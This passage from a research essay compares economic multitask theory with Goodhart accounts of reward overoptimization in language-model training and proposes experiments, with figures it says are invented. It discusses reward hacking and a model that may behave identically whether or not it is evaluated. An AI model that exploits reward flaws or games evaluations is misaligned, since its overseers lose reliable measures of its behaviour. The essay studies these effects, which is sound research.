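The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues also competes with multitask theory. It already predicts which way an attribute will move, as it did for sycophancy, without any economics. In the Gaussian model, several of the predictions below follow directly from the theorem. Confirming those predictions would count against the narrow Goodhart account but would not show that the economic model is needed. The economic model is more general in one respect, because it allows penalties other than KL divergence.

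### Losses without measurement error

Multitask theory predicts that an unrewarded quality can fall even when the reward measures its target perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how much effort a worker moves away from task 2 depends on the pay rate for task 1 and the cost of effort, not on the error in measuring task 1. Under the narrow Goodhart account, a reward for word count has no measurement error for training to exploit, because a program counts words exactly.

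Skalse and colleagues partly share the multitask prediction, since their reward for cleaning the attic measures that task perfectly. But their definition shows only that a loss is possible. A robot with time for all three rooms could clean them all without losing any reward. Whether it neglects the kitchen depends on whether cleaning the attic makes it harder to clean the kitchen too, an effect that the economic model includes but their definition omits.

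The best existing evidence is that models abstained less after training on mathematics with a checkable reward. A cleaner test would reward only word count and check the accuracy of the full answers. Researchers would first sort prompts by whether the reference model's longer answers are more or less accurate than its shorter ones, then train a separate copy of the model on each group. The same exact reward should lower accuracy in the group where longer answers are less accurate and raise it in the group where they are more accurate.

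### Complements that rise together

In the multitask account, when two qualities are complements, rewarding one should improve the other, and the improvement lasts as long as the two remain positively correlated in the current model's answers. The narrow Goodhart account also allows an early improvement, since developers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want, but it predicts that the improvement will reverse as optimization continues.

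Gao and colleagues give an example that shows where the accounts differ. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to favour length. They expect selection on length to produce longer answers of no higher quality. That is correct if the language model learns to pad. But ideal training with a KL penalty only reweights answers the reference model already writes, and the longer ones tend to be more informative. If length is the sum of informativeness and unrelated padding, each with variance 1, then length rises by 2β and informativeness by β in the Gaussian model.

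Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between selecting among existing cases and intervening to create new ones, and real training may do some of each. Several unrewarded abilities improved in earlier experiments, but researchers mostly hadn't predicted this. A better test would take perhaps 20 pairs of attributes, estimate each pair's correlation from the reference model's answers, and publish the expected signs before training. Researchers could then reward one attribute in each pair and check how often the other moved as expected, and whether failures coincide with answers the reference model would hardly ever write.

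### Better checks and lower substitutes

Multitask theory predicts that checking facts more accurately strengthens the reward for accuracy and so reduces any qualities that compete with it. Under the narrow Goodhart account, a more accurate check reduces the error in the reward and gives no reason for other qualities to suffer.

Suppose a program grades 30 percent of answers incorrectly, at random. A correct answer then raises the average reward by only 0.4 times as much as it would with a perfect program (0.7 − 0.3). In the Gaussian model with β = 1, where accuracy and warmth each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, repairing the program would raise the reward weight on accuracy from 0.4 to 1 and the loss of warmth from 0.2 to 0.5.

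A fitted reward model does not adjust for this, but an employer could. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that incentives for one task become more desirable as performance on competing tasks becomes easier to measure, so the employer would consider paying more for warmth too.

Mahmoud and colleagues found smaller overall losses with a more accurate judge, as a Goodhart account predicts. But that judge was better at checking every criterion in the rubric, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of measuring one quality better. Human raters would also complicate a test. Raters who check facts rely less on tone, which directly lowers the reward for a warm tone. Scoring accuracy with a program that makes random errors at a known rate avoids this problem. Researchers could reduce the error rate from 40 percent to zero in steps, leave the other reward weights unchanged, and measure the competing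 quality with a separate test.

### When losses begin

In the Gaussian model, an unrewarded substitute falls in proportion to β from the start of training. The KL divergence is proportional to β², so the loss grows with the square root of the KL divergence. When training reaches a quarter of its final KL divergence, half of the final loss should already have occurred. Under the narrow Goodhart account, there should be little loss until answers leave the familiar range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) associates extremal error with a sharp change that is hard to anticipate, and Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly.

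Either account can explain the curve that Gao and colleagues found, so the curve doesn't distinguish between them. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how an error in the reward can produce it. The reference model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (0.6) 49 percent of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2 percent of the time. The reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a misleading score that favours the bad answer. If that score is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, average quality rises from 0.74 in the reference model to 0.82 at β = 10, then falls to 0.47 at β = 50.

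Multitask theory can generate a similar curve without any error. Suppose value is 2 − exp(−q1) − exp(−q2), so raising an attribute adds more value when it is low. The reward gives q1 a weight of 1 and q2 a weight of 0, and the correlation is −0.5. Training then raises q1 by β and lowers q2 by 0.5β. Total value rises until β reaches 0.46, then falls back to its starting level at 0.96, although q2 falls from the start. Separating the two accounts requires tracking each attribute instead of a combined score.

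There is little evidence about the first steps of training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimization can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete. The early drop in labelling accuracy in Yuan's experiment fits the multitask account, but the learning rate may have caused it. Gao and colleagues note that their reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, because its slope there is infinite. Researchers could save the model every few steps, record the KL divergence and the unrewarded quality, and compare how well the data fit a square-root curve and one that stays flat until a threshold.

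Even an early loss would not rule out every Goodhart account. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that if extreme rewards are common enough, the average reward can grow without limit within any KL budget, however small. Researchers would therefore need to use a reward with a maximum value.

### More tokens or more KL divergence

If two qualities compete for a limited resource such as tokens, more of that resource should ease the trade-off. A model that must answer in 50 words has to choose between an explanation and a caveat, while one with 200 words can include both. Under the narrow Goodhart account, there is no reason to expect a higher limit to protect the unrewarded quality, and longer answers may offer more ways to exploit an error in the reward.

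Multitask theory predicts that allowing more KL divergence helps only if something also protects the unrewarded quality. If developers weaken the penalty and change nothing else, that quality falls further. In the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of −0.5, holding the unrewarded attribute at its old level would cut the gain in the rewarded one from 0.80 to 0.69 at the same KL divergence. Allowing one-third more KL divergence would restore the full gain. When the reward is a flawed proxy, by contrast, Aouad and colleagues find that KL divergence beyond about ln M brings no further benefit.

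An experiment could train the same model under response limits of 50, 100 and 200 words, rewarding one exactly measured attribute. As the limit rises, the other attribute should decline less per unit of gain in the rewarded one. If it doesn't, tokens were not the scarce resource. Researchers would need to estimate the reference model's correlations separately at each limit, since a tight limit can itself make two attributes negatively correlated. They should also use one training method throughout, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar effect.

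### The same rewards spread over several models

Economists expect less crowding out when each competing task goes to a different worker, even if the pay for each task stays the same. Under the narrow Goodhart account, two models trained on the same flawed rewards would exploit the same flaws, so splitting the tasks between them should make little difference.

The correspondence between effort costs and KL divergence also predicts no benefit from training separate models for different tasks. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, so one model trained on both mathematics and conversation would give the same answers as two specialists. If the specialists do better, they must have avoided something the exact solution omits, such as competition for shared weights. Even if they do no better, the multitask account may still hold within each answer.

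The controlled comparison outlined earlier, between separate models and one trained on everything, could use adapters with the same rewards and the same total number of weights. Researchers should repeat it with larger adapters, because adding weights should reduce competition for the shared ones.

### Symmetric cross-effects

Paying for attribute A should move attribute B as much as paying for B moves A. The derivation is standard mathematics, but this use of it does not come from any of the works cited here. It starts from Holmstrom and Milgrom's table of effort responses, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the cost function. For any smooth cost function, C12 equals C21, its counterpart with the tasks swapped, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The inverse of a symmetric matrix is also symmetric, so

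dt2/dα1 = dt1/dα2

In the earlier example with substitute tasks, both sides equal −0.67.

Preference training has the same property in theory. If the reward is a1·q1 + a2·q2, the average of q2 changes with a1 at the rate β × Cov(q1, q2), where the covariance is under the current model. The average of q1 changes with a2 at the same rate, because covariance doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This holds even if the attributes aren't Gaussian or have different units, such as words and percentage points, as long as each reward weight is expressed per unit of its attribute.

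The narrow Goodhart account does not predict this equality. Each reward has its own errors, so a reward for length might greatly reduce accuracy while a reward for accuracy does not affect length.

Real training could break the symmetry for several reasons:

- The equality concerns small changes from the same starting point. A large reward for A and a large reward for B lead to different models, where the covariances may differ.
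- An attribute may have no room to move, as when a model already gets every answer right.
- A reward that pays a bonus for reaching a target has no constant pay rate.
- Some algorithms rescale rewards during training, so the pay rate that training uses is not the one the developers chose. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, a common optimizer, ignores the overall scale of the loss. Without a KL penalty, doubling every pay rate may therefore change little.
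- Training may stop before it reaches the optimum, and one attribute may be easier to learn than the other.

If symmetry failed for a particular training method, that would be evidence against the economic model as a description of that method, and researchers would have to find out which of the model's assumptions did not hold.

### A worked experiment

The following design uses one set of runs to test both for losses without measurement error and for symmetric effects. All the figures are invented. For each prompt, a language model receives 20 words and must write a paragraph that uses as many of them as possible in as little text as possible. Attribute A is the number of given words used. Attribute B is brevity, measured as the number of words by which the paragraph falls below a 200-word limit, divided by ten. A program can count both exactly.

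Researchers first sample many answers to each prompt from the reference model. Suppose A has a variance of 4, B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8, since paragraphs that use more of the words tend to be longer. The researchers then train with reward weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on each attribute, in all nine combinations, with β fixed at 1, and estimate how much each attribute changes per unit of weight.

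| Change in | Multitask: pay for A | Multitask: pay for B | Narrow Goodhart: pay for A | Narrow Goodhart: pay for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (given words used) | +4.0 | −0.8 | Above 0 | 0 |
| B (tens of words saved) | −0.8 | +1.0 | 0 | Above 0 |

The multitask figures are β times the variances and covariance in the reference model's answers. The narrow Goodhart account does not predict the size of the direct effects, but it does predict that there are no cross-effects, because neither measure contains an error.

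If the reward gives a weight of 0.4 to using the given words (A) and no weight to brevity (B), the model should use 1.6 more of the given words and write about 3 more words in total. Even if brevity is also given a weight of 0.2, it should still end up 0.12 below its starting level.

If all four responses match the multitask figures, the covariance theorem explains them and the economic model adds nothing. If the two cross-effects are equal but smaller, say −0.5 each, training behaves as though it maximizes reward minus some penalty other than the KL term, such as an implicit limit on drift. In that case the economic model would fit the results, but the KL calculation would not. Cross-effects of −0.8 and −0.1 would contradict both, unless one of the complications listed above explains the difference. If cross-effects appear only at the highest reward rates, a threshold is more likely. If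 brevity falls equally in every run, including the one with a reward rate of zero, the training process has caused the loss.

Five runs of each combination, 45 in total, would be affordable with a small model. With 2,000 answers per run, the sampling error in the average of A would be about 0.04, compared with an expected cross-effect of 0.32 at the highest reward rate. Differences between runs could be larger than the sampling error, as they were in Yuan's study, so five runs may not be enough. Repeating the experiment with a positively correlated pair would test whether complements improve.

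### Tests that Wang and Huang propose

Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that the evaluation does not cover. Their theory predicts that those qualities get worse as the number of tools grows. A Goodhart account would probably predict the same, because an agent with more tools produces longer and less familiar work. More tools also make a task harder for an untrained model, so the test should measure how much training changes each quality for each set of tools.

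A sharper test would compare ten tools that pass results to one another with ten that work independently. Wang and Huang attribute the deterioration to interactions between tools, so the connected tools should cause more neglect. If both sets do equal harm, their argument about pairs of tools is wrong, even if adding tools makes things worse.

They also propose experiments through an API, which lets outside programs use a finished model. Researchers would vary the agent's budget, the number of qualities evaluated, the number of tools and the reward weights. They can tell the model how its work will be scored, but they usually don't train it on that score. The experiments would therefore test how a finished model responds to instructions, which may differ from how training changes it. The same problem affects the proposed method for estimating λ, the share of an agent's objective that comes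 from the reward. The method compares behaviour with and without evaluation, but a trained model may behave identically in both cases even if the reward shaped everything it does.

Their other test checks whether an agent's choices are consistent enough to come from maximizing anything. It uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition from consumer theory that rules out contradictory choices. Suppose a model has a limit of 100 tokens for facts and examples. When a fact takes 20 tokens and an example takes 10, it gives 4 facts and 2 examples. When the lengths are reversed, it gives 2 facts and 4 examples. Each time, the other combination would have taken only 80 tokens, so the model has chosen each combination over the other when both fit within the limit. No fixed objective that values both facts and examples can explain this.

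An agent that passes the test could still be neglecting accuracy or exploiting errors in a reward, because the axiom requires only that its choices be consistent. A failure would be more informative, because it would count against Wang and Huang's assumption that agents act as if they maximize a fixed objective. Language models vary their answers at random, so the test would have to average many answers to distinguish chance variation from inconsistency.
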